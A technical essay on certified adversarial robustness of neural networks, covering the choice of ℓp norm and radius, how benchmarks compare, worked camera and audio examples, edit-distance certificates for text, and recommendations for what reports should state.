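An ℓ∞ limit suits errors that affect every value separately, each up to a known maximum, such as the rounding errors of digital sensors. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of ℓ∞ to sensors' limited precision, since a change smaller than that precision shouldn't matter. It calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because people also notice how many pixels change. Rounding to 8 bits moves a value by at most half a step, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/255 covers it. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 is already sufficient, because it converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255. The customary ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is 16 times the maximum rounding error, so rounding can justify the choice of norm but not a radius that large.

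An ℓ2 limit suits a disturbance with limited total energy, because the energy of a sampled signal is proportional to the sum of its squared sample values, which is the squared ℓ2 norm. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording that sounds to people like "What is the time?" but that a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". If the attacker plays the added sound through a weak loudspeaker, its power and the length of the clip limit the energy. The attacker can still spread that energy over the whole clip or put it into a single click.

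The ℓ1 norm suits changes concentrated in a few values, and so does ℓ0, which counts the values that change. (Strictly, ℓ0 isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count.) In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept as realistic an ℓ0 limit used in earlier work on spam detection. Spammers often misspell the words that filters look for, which can change a few features of a message and leave the rest alone.

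If k input values change, each staying between 0 and 1, the perturbation has an ℓ1 size of at most k and an ℓ2 size of at most √k. A colour pixel has three values, so covering every possible change to one pixel takes a radius of 3 in ℓ1 or 1.73 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 radius is about four times 108/255. In ℓ∞ it takes a radius of 1, twice the largest radius that a classifier can certify for images of two different classes.

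### Are ℓp balls the right target?

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. They could not find a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the video, because their viewers don't mind. Malware authors can rewrite any code that isn't essential to the attack.

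Mangal and colleagues reply that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement, not a complete defence. If a meaningless change to the pixels alters the prediction, the network must be relying on something that no person would use to recognise the object. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons other than security to study small perturbations. Their objection is also weak when the perturbations come from sensor error, because there is no attacker to choose an easier method and the manufacturer can measure the limit of the error. But the objection is a reason not to use an ℓp certificate as the main defence of a spam filter or a copyright detector.

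Another dispute concerns human perception. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small ℓp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image can move it by more than 15 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞. To show that it isn't sufficient, they asked 399 people to label images. Some images were unaltered, some had changes meant to fool only a network, and some had changes of similar size meant to fool people as well. These are the average shares of correct labels:

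| Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These changes are much larger than most certificates cover. An ℓ2 size of 6 is 14 times 108/255, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people. Still, the ℓ∞ result shows that separation between classes isn't a safe guide to the radius. Half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 0.106, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could certify every image at radius 0.1. It would then guarantee the original label for many altered images that most people no longer label that way.

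A better measure of similarity would address both complaints, but nobody has one that could be used in a certificate. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions attacks that are hard to specify mathematically, such as fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning formally. Using a second network to judge similarity wouldn't help, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. Sharif and colleagues tested SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity with a maximum of 1. It gave 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 for pictures of two different animals.

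*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem. A network can certify adversarial examples too, so a certificate doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the input. Mangal and colleagues describe what it does guarantee. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by less than ε to x′, and the network certifies x′ at radius ε. Then x lies inside the certified ball around x′, so both images get the same prediction. If the network certifies a wrong prediction for x′ at radius ε, then either it was already wrong about x or the attacker moved x by ε or more.

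Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who are known to stay within the limit. They doubt that anyone deploying a system can know its attackers' limits, and they warn that an attacker can switch to another norm. So the disagreement is mostly about the threat model, not the mathematics. They also warn that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users. For a by-construction certificate, this means hiding the scores too, because anyone who knows the Lipschitz constant can calculate the radius from them.

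Robustness can also cost ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who can submit any image may simply try unaltered ones until the network makes a mistake, and a defence that raises the error rate makes this easier. Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and certified robustness don't conflict in principle if the classes are far enough apart. In current networks they often do, so it matters how common attacks are. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers who stay within the certified radius, the expected accuracy is at least

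(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy.

At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, AOL Large has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated data, has 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy. If we average each model's clean and certified accuracy, weighted by the shares of clean and attacked inputs, AOL Large is the better choice only if more than 70% of inputs are attacks.

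### Where the usual radii come from

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers ℓ∞ because it allows large perturbations that leave the label unchanged. His examples include a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Changing every pixel by 0.3 leaves a digit readable but has an ℓ2 size of 8.4, so an ℓ2 ball around the 7 that included such changes would also include the 9. In ℓ∞ the two digits are 0.996 apart, more than three times the 0.3 change. Goodfellow notes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 do better in other examples.

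The smallest customary ℓ2 radii appear to come from ℓ∞ radii through the formula ε₂ = ε∞ · √(n/π), where n is the number of pixels. On MNIST, this gives the customary 0.1 × √(784/π) ≈ 1.58, and on CIFAR-10, 2/255 × √(1,024/π) ≈ 36/255. This is an inference from the numbers, not documented history. If it is right, the CIFAR-10 radius ignores the three colour channels, and using all 3,072 values would have given about 63/255.

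Later work has kept these radii so that results can be compared with earlier ones. Prach and colleagues selected the training settings of their networks by certified accuracy at 36/255, so their networks aren't necessarily the best possible at 108/255. According to Mangal and colleagues, VNN-COMP, the main competition for verification tools, tested only ℓ∞ perturbations as of 2023. Researchers therefore tend to report results for each family of methods in the norm it handles best.

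### Do the benchmarks pose equally hard tasks?

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little without information about the dataset, because a ball of that radius around an image might contain every other sample or none. One way to provide this information is to compare each radius with half the smallest distance between classes, using the distances that Risse and colleagues measured.

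| Benchmark | Largest radius possible for every image | Benchmark radius as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 0.44 | 23% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.44 | 68% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 1.52 | 104% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.135 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.135 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 1.8 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | 1.8 | 23% |

By this measure, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 108/255 in ℓ2 are about equally demanding on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies are also similar, at 40.39% for SortNet and between 42.5% and 49.0% for the ℓ2 networks trained without generated data. On MNIST the ℓ2 benchmark is harder than either ℓ∞ benchmark, and no classifier could meet it on every image. But the measure depends only on the closest pair of images and doesn't account for how hard it is to learn a classifier that works on new images.

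The percentages refer to different sets of perturbations, so they couldn't be used to rank the networks even if the two benchmarks were equally hard. LipNeXt's certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 don't cover a change of 2/255 to every input value, and SortNet's at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 don't cover a change of 36/255 to one value. A fair ranking requires certificates from each network that cover all of the same threat model.

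### A procedure

1. **Describe the perturbation in the units that the network receives.** Establish which values can change, by how much, and whether by chance or by design. Include any preprocessing. If the system divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, an error of 2/255 becomes 8/255.
2. **Choose a norm and a radius.** The ball should contain every realistic perturbation and as few unrealistic ones as possible. If only an enormous ball would do, an ℓp certificate is the wrong tool.
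3. **Compare the radius with the distance between classes.** If it exceeds half the smallest distance, some images can't have a certificate at that radius.
4. **Check whether one ball contains another.** If a certificate for a different norm already covers the chosen ball, the designer can use it as it is.
5. **Calculate the converted radius** that each available family of networks would need, and look for its certified accuracy at that radius.
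6. **Choose the network family or a verifier.** A system that needs a certificate for each input in real time needs a by-construction network. If a check before release is enough, a conventional network with a verifier is also an option.

### A camera with an error of 2/255 per value

Suppose a camera produces 32 × 32 colour images, and its specification allows each channel value to be wrong by up to 2/255. The threat model is then the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it has radius 110.9/255, so an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 or 108/255 doesn't cover every error the specification allows.

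The CIFAR-10 results give three candidates. SortNet certifies 56.94% of test images at exactly this radius. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated data, has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, just short of what the camera requires. Jiang and colleagues trained a conventional network for ℓ∞ that has a clean accuracy of 79.2%, and a verifier certifies 60.3% of the 1,000 images tested. The verifier gives the strongest guarantee if there is time to run it. If every image needs an immediate certificate, SortNet is the straightforward choice, but LipNeXt is attractive if most images have little error.

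The answer changes if the errors are random. Suppose that each error is independent and equally likely to take any value between −2/255 and 2/255. The ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation is then almost always close to

√3,072 × 2/(255√3) ≈ 64/255.

An ℓ2 certificate at 72/255 would cover nearly all such errors, and the largest LipNeXt certifies 68.6% of images at that radius. However, the radius needed depends on how the errors are distributed. If each error is a whole number from −2 to 2, with all five values equally likely, the typical ℓ2 size rises to 78/255. If the camera makes the whole image too bright, the errors all have the same sign and the certificate must cover the full 110.9/255.

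The ℓ2 radius needed to cover the same camera error also depends on image size. At 224 × 224 pixels it is 3.04, three times the larger of the usual ImageNet radii. The smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues certify some images at a radius of 3.5, which would cover the error, but those certificates hold only with high probability.

### A sound with limited energy

Suppose a network classifies one-second audio clips with 16,000 samples, each between −1 and 1. A typical sample has a magnitude of about 0.1, so the clip's energy (the sum of its squared samples) is about 16,000 × 0.01 = 160. The designer wants the certificate to cover any added sound with up to 1% of that energy, or 1.6, so the threat model is the ℓ2 ball of radius √1.6 ≈ 1.26.

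An ℓ∞ certificate can't cover this ball. The attacker could put all the energy into a single sample, so the ℓ∞ radius would also have to be 1.26. But every clip is within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from silence, so clips from two different classes can't both have a certified ℓ∞ radius above 1. An ℓ2-Lipschitz network is therefore the natural choice. Its certificate would also guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 1.26/√16,000 = 0.01, which covers a faint hiss throughout the clip.

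ℓ2 has another advantage for signals. Many systems convert sound into frequencies before classifying it, and a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 length, so the limit of 1.26 still applies afterwards. The ℓ∞ size can change greatly. A steady tone spreads over all the samples of a clip, but the transform can gather it into one coefficient about 89 times as large as the tone's peak. Later steps, such as taking logarithms, may stretch distances, and the designer would have to include their Lipschitz constants.

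The radius also depends on the length of the clip if the attacker's power is limited instead of their energy. Ten seconds of the same added sound has ten times the energy of one second, so the ℓ2 radius rises to 4. The CIFAR-10 accuracies don't carry over to audio, so the designer would have to train a network and measure its certified accuracy at these radii.

### Leaving the choice until after training

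A conventional network has no built-in norm, so a verifier can check its robustness in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 after training, which is useful when the designer doesn't yet know where the network will operate. But the check can take a long time. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reports that a semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and a looser linear program about 5 minutes. Checking 10,000 test images on that processor would take about 174 days with the semidefinite program and 35 with the linear one. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per image on a small ResNet and still finished on no more than 80% of images.

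Verifying a conventional network in three norms means repeating the work for each. By contrast, Prach and colleagues trained each of their ℓ2-Lipschitz networks within 24 hours on one graphics processor. The comparison is rough because the hardware and networks differ, but training a separate network with a built-in certificate for each norm may take less computation than verifying one conventional network in all three. More exact comparisons are scarce. Cullen and colleagues note that VNN-COMP measures running times under controlled conditions but leaves out Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing.

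Training can also limit the norms in which a network can be certified. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained for a single norm could be certified on almost no inputs in the other norm, despite having the same architecture. Training can also limit which verification methods work on a network. The linear program in the 2018 paper is tight when few ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the allowed perturbations. In a network trained for that method, about 20% of ReLUs switched for a typical input, compared with 75% in a network trained for a gradient-based bound. Both methods gave useless certificates, with more than 90% error, on networks not trained for them.

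Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is mainly useful when training prepares the network for it. As of 2023, they knew of no method that had certified a meaningful share of inputs in ℓ2 for adversarially trained networks as large as those in VNN-COMP. Jiang and colleagues have since verified seven-layer networks in all three norms, but they trained those networks to be certified. A designer who expects to need several norms should therefore train for all of them, even if the final choice of threat model can wait.

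## What may be claimed about other kinds of perturbation?

Images also change in ways that people don't normally measure in ℓp norms, such as when the lighting gets brighter, a sticker covers part of a sign, or the camera moves slightly. A claim that a certified network tolerates such a change can rest on showing that the change stays within the certified ℓp ball, on a separate proof, or on an attack that failed.

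A claim that a network is robust to another kind of perturbation is implied by the existing certificate if every perturbation of that kind lies inside the certified ball. The certified accuracy is then also a minimum for the network's accuracy under the new perturbations. The claim is certified separately if someone proves it for the same network by another method, which also gives a minimum. It is only tested if someone attacked the network and counted the images it still classified correctly. That count gives a maximum, because a better attack could lower it.

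Suppose a network certifies 50% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. This implies at least 50% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. If a verifier proves 55% at that ℓ∞ radius and an attack leaves 70% of images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. Without a proof or a test, it could be anything up to the clean accuracy.

### How large are ordinary changes to an image?

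A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, so brightening each by 1/255, or one 8-bit step, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √3,072/255 ≈ 55.4/255. This change is barely visible, but an ℓ2 certificate at radius 36/255 doesn't cover it. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 covers uniform brightness changes of up to 1.95/255, and an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers such changes of up to 8/255.

A 2 × 2 colour patch changes only 12 values, but each can change by up to 1, so the change can have an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of √12 ≈ 3.46. Even on a uniform grey image, where no value can change by more than 0.5, the ℓ2 size can be 1.73, about four times 108/255. An ℓ1 radius of 12 would cover every such patch. That radius is well below half the smallest ℓ1 distance between classes in the sample of Risse and colleagues, but it is three times the ℓ1 radius of 4 that Levine and Feizi certified.

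Shifting an image sideways by one pixel replaces each value with its neighbour's. Ignoring the border, the shift's ℓ2 size is √3,072 times the root-mean-square difference between neighbours. If the values have standard deviation s and neighbours have correlation c, that difference is s√(2(1 − c)). With s = 0.25 and c = 0.95, which are plausible for small photographs but not measured, the ℓ2 size is about 4.4. With c = 0.99, it is still about 2. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 would cover the shift at the same s only if c exceeded 0.9995.

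The table compares these changes with the usual CIFAR-10 certificates. The ramp brightens evenly from black to white across the image, and the edge is a vertical boundary between a black half and a white half. The shift repeats the border column in both images.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Customary certificates that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value brighter by 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.217 | 12.05 | ℓ∞ 2/255 and 8/255, ℓ2 72/255 and 108/255 |
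| Every value brighter by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| 2 × 2 patch, full range | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | None |
| One-pixel shift of a ramp | 8.2/255 | 1.76 | 96 | None |
| One-pixel shift of an edge | 1 | 9.8 | 96 | None |

A larger ball wouldn't solve the problem for shifts. The estimate of 4.4 exceeds 3.61, the smallest ℓ2 distance between images of different classes in the same sample, so a ball of that size can contain an image from another class.

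Several small balls can cover a shift that is too large for one. If the software blends neighbouring values linearly when it shifts an image by a fraction of a pixel, the images between no shift and a full pixel lie on a straight line of length 4.4. A certificate of radius 108/255 covers a segment of length 0.85, so the balls around six evenly spaced images, all certified at this radius, cover the whole line. Neighbouring balls overlap, so the prediction must be the same in all six.

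This doesn't work for patches. A patch can be in any of 961 positions, and its 12 values vary freely at each one. Comparing volumes shows that covering a single position would take more than 22,000 balls of radius 108/255. With one forward pass per ball, covering every position would take over 20 million passes per image.

### Certified rotations and patches

Jiang and colleagues certified such changes separately. They took networks trained with CURE, their method for several norms, and applied one verifier for geometric transformations and another for patches. A geometric verifier typically treats a quantity such as the angle of rotation as an unknown within a range. It calculates how far each pixel value can vary over that range and checks the network on the resulting box of images.

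These are the certified accuracies, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, or at one of the two:

| Training | Average | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 28.1 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 12.2 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 34.9 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
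| CURE-Max | 32.0 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| CURE-Random | 34.1 | 35.1 | 40.9 | 26.2 |
| CURE-Scratch | 32.9 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 |

Training for two norms raises the average by four to seven points over ℓ∞ training. CURE-Joint has the highest average in the paper's reported numbers, although CURE-Scratch is labelled the best in the caption. Some of the transformations are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of an 8-bit step, and an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 would imply robustness to it.

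The zeros for ℓ2 training are odd, because an image that is safe for every rotation up to 10° is also safe up to 2°, and a 2% shear moves no pixel by more than about a third of a pixel's width. The drop from 36.6% to zero may therefore come more from loose bounds in the verifier than from fragility in the network.

On MNIST the benefit almost disappears. CURE-Scratch averages 64.0% over four sets of transformations, compared with 63.4% for ℓ∞ training, and CURE-Max and CURE-Random do slightly worse than ℓ∞ training. Shifts are especially hard to certify. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the best network certifies 24.3% of digits, although its clean accuracy is 98.0%.

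For 2 × 2 patches, the certified accuracies in per cent are:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 0.0 | 68.9 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2 | 68.5 |
| CURE-Max | 0.1 | 65.8 |
| CURE-Random | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 10.1 | 77.4 |

None of these results follows from an ℓp certificate at the training radii. On MNIST, a patch can have an ℓ2 size of 2 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, which exceed the training radii of 1 and 0.3. The CIFAR-10 networks in this table were trained at much smaller radii than those in the geometric tests, including 1/255 in ℓ∞. The paper's abstract reports gains on CIFAR-10 of 6.8 points for geometric changes and 16.0 for patches, but these come from different networks, the first from CURE-Joint and the second from CURE-Random.

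Jiang and colleagues suggest that many other perturbations can be approximated by ℓp-bounded ones. To support this, they compare the output bounds of their networks with those of networks trained on geometric transformations. For rotations of up to 10°, the overlap is 0.277 with CURE-Scratch and 0.141 with ℓ∞ training. The larger overlap is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't establish it. The overlap is also 0.10 higher with CURE-Scratch on the set that includes scaling and contrast, but there CURE-Scratch certifies only 1.6 points more than ℓ∞ training.

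They also describe ℓp robustness as "the bedrock" for robustness to other perturbations. The zeros for ℓ2-trained networks show that a network can have certified robustness in one norm but none to rotations or patches. Elsewhere they make the more modest claim that the robustness is broader than single-norm training provides, but not universal.

Geometric training doesn't provide ℓp robustness either. A network trained on rotations of up to 10° certifies 1.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. Networks trained on the other two sets of transformations reach 32.2% and 33.2%. The paper lists the same ℓ2 accuracy (22.8%) and the same ℓ1 accuracy (38.0%) for all three networks. Such a match is unlikely for separate networks and may be a copying error, but the ℓ∞ results alone support the conclusion.

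### A text experiment without certificates

Jiang and colleagues also applied CURE to BERT, a language model, for judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The training perturbations changed the model's internal representation of the text, not the words. Certifying a model of this size was infeasible, so they attacked it with two programs that replace words with synonyms. These are the percentages of sentences still classified correctly:

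| Training | PWWS attack | TextFooler attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| ℓ2 | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| CURE-Max | 24.0 | 15.6 |
| CURE-Scratch | 28.4 | 17.6 |

CURE-Scratch withstands both attacks best, but 17.6% is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the substitutions TextFooler is allowed to make. These results do not establish a certified radius under any distance between texts.

### A certificate measured in edits

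The argument that turns a margin into a radius works for any distance. Let g(x) be the score gap between the predicted class and a rival, and suppose that for all inputs

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · dist(x, x′).

The gap g stays above zero for every input closer to x than g(x)/G. This holds even if the inputs aren't lists of numbers, but the designer has to know G for the chosen distance. A network built for images under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm doesn't provide this constant for text.

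Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, designed a network with a built-in robustness certificate for Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It is 1 for "cat" and "chat", which have no ℓp distance because their lengths differ.

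Their network turns each character into a vector, combines neighbouring vectors in convolutional layers with ReLU, adds up the results over the whole text and calculates the class scores. Levenshtein distance applies only to the characters, so for the later steps they use a distance between sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, replacing one costs the distance between the old and new vectors, and the cheapest series of edits determines the distance. Each step then has its own constant:

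- For the character vectors, it is the largest length of any vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in its window.
- For ReLU and the final addition, it is 1.
- For the scores, it is the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

G is the product of the layers' constants, and the certified number of edits is g/G, rounded down. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, so G is at most 1. A gap g of 2.6 then certifies at least two edits.

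The designer still has to choose an ℓp norm for the vectors inside the network. This no longer changes what the certificate covers, but it affects how many texts the network certifies. On AG-News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, networks that use ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certify 34.5%, 38.8% and 32.3% of texts against one edit. The table shows the best norm for each dataset at one edit, with all figures in per cent:

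| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

The exact figures come from trying every possible single edit, which meant up to 85,686 variants for one AG-News text. This took about 29 seconds per text, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the certificate. Two edits allow too many variants to check exhaustively. On AG-News, the certified robustness at one edit is 23 points below the exact figure. The Fake-News results are much better but come from only 50 texts.

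On SST-2, a constant classifier would certify about 56% of texts against any number of edits, while the trained network certifies 18.69% at one edit. AG-News has four equally common classes, so a constant classifier would certify 25%. The trained network certifies more than that at one edit but not at two.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning changes. Changing "now" to "not" takes one edit and can reverse a sentence, while changing "good" to "excellent" takes nine. A certificate for one or two edits is useful against typing errors, but it doesn't cover the synonym attacks in the BERT experiment.

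The experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls Levenshtein distance "a principled foundation" for discussing Lipschitz continuity in language models. The distance is a reasonable choice, but transformers, which most current language models use, still lack such certificates. They usually merge characters into larger units before processing them, and changing one character can alter those units. Another obstacle, as Brau and colleagues explain, is that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights it applies to its input depend on that input.

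*AdaptDel* (2025) uses randomised smoothing instead. It certifies robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions by randomly deleting parts of the input.

### Three claims of generality

In the paper that introduced ℓ∞-distance nets, Zhang and colleagues describe a network that "naturally resists local adversarial attacks". Their theorem covers attacks that are small in ℓ∞. A small patch is local in the everyday sense, but its ℓ∞ size can be 1, which is too large for any useful certificate. Zhang and colleagues name ℓ∞ later in the quoted sentence, so the full claim is accurate, though the phrase is misleading when quoted alone.

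*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents "a general class of robustness certificates" for networks that label every pixel of an image. The certificates are general in that they apply to different measures of performance, such as the share of correct pixels or the share of an object that the network misses. The perturbation must still be bounded in an ℓp norm, and the paper's trained networks use ℓ2.

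In the paper's certificate for pixel accuracy, each correctly labelled pixel has its own radius, and an attacker who wants to change several labels must move the outputs for all of them. The squared radii of the changed pixels can therefore add up to at most ε², where ε is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. If the three weakest pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a perturbation of size 0.3 can change at most two labels. The same method gives guarantees for other measures of performance, but not for other kinds of perturbation. On the paper's 1,024 × 1,024 colour images, even brightening every value by 1/255 is a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 7.

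Brau and colleagues call Lipschitz control "a general framework" for guaranteed stability and note that the derivation of the certificate doesn't need an ℓp norm. The edit-distance network supports this. The method therefore extends to other distances, but an existing network's certificate holds only for the distance for which its designer calculated the Lipschitz constant.

### What a report should state

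To let readers judge what a certificate covers, a report should give:

- the norm, the radius and the certified accuracy at that radius;
- the range of the input values, and any rescaling before the first layer;
- the number of input dimensions d, with every channel counted;
- the radii that the certificate implies in other norms;
- how the program calculates the Lipschitz constant, and with what numerical precision;
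- for every other perturbation mentioned, whether robustness is implied, certified separately or only tested, with the verifier or attack and the number of inputs.

For the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, the main result would be 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and d = 3,072. This implies at least the same certified accuracy at radii of 108/255 in ℓ1 and 1.95/255 in ℓ∞, so it also covers a uniform brightness change of one 8-bit step. It does not cover a change of two steps, a full-range 2 × 2 patch or a rotation of 10°, so claims about these would need a separate certificate or a test.
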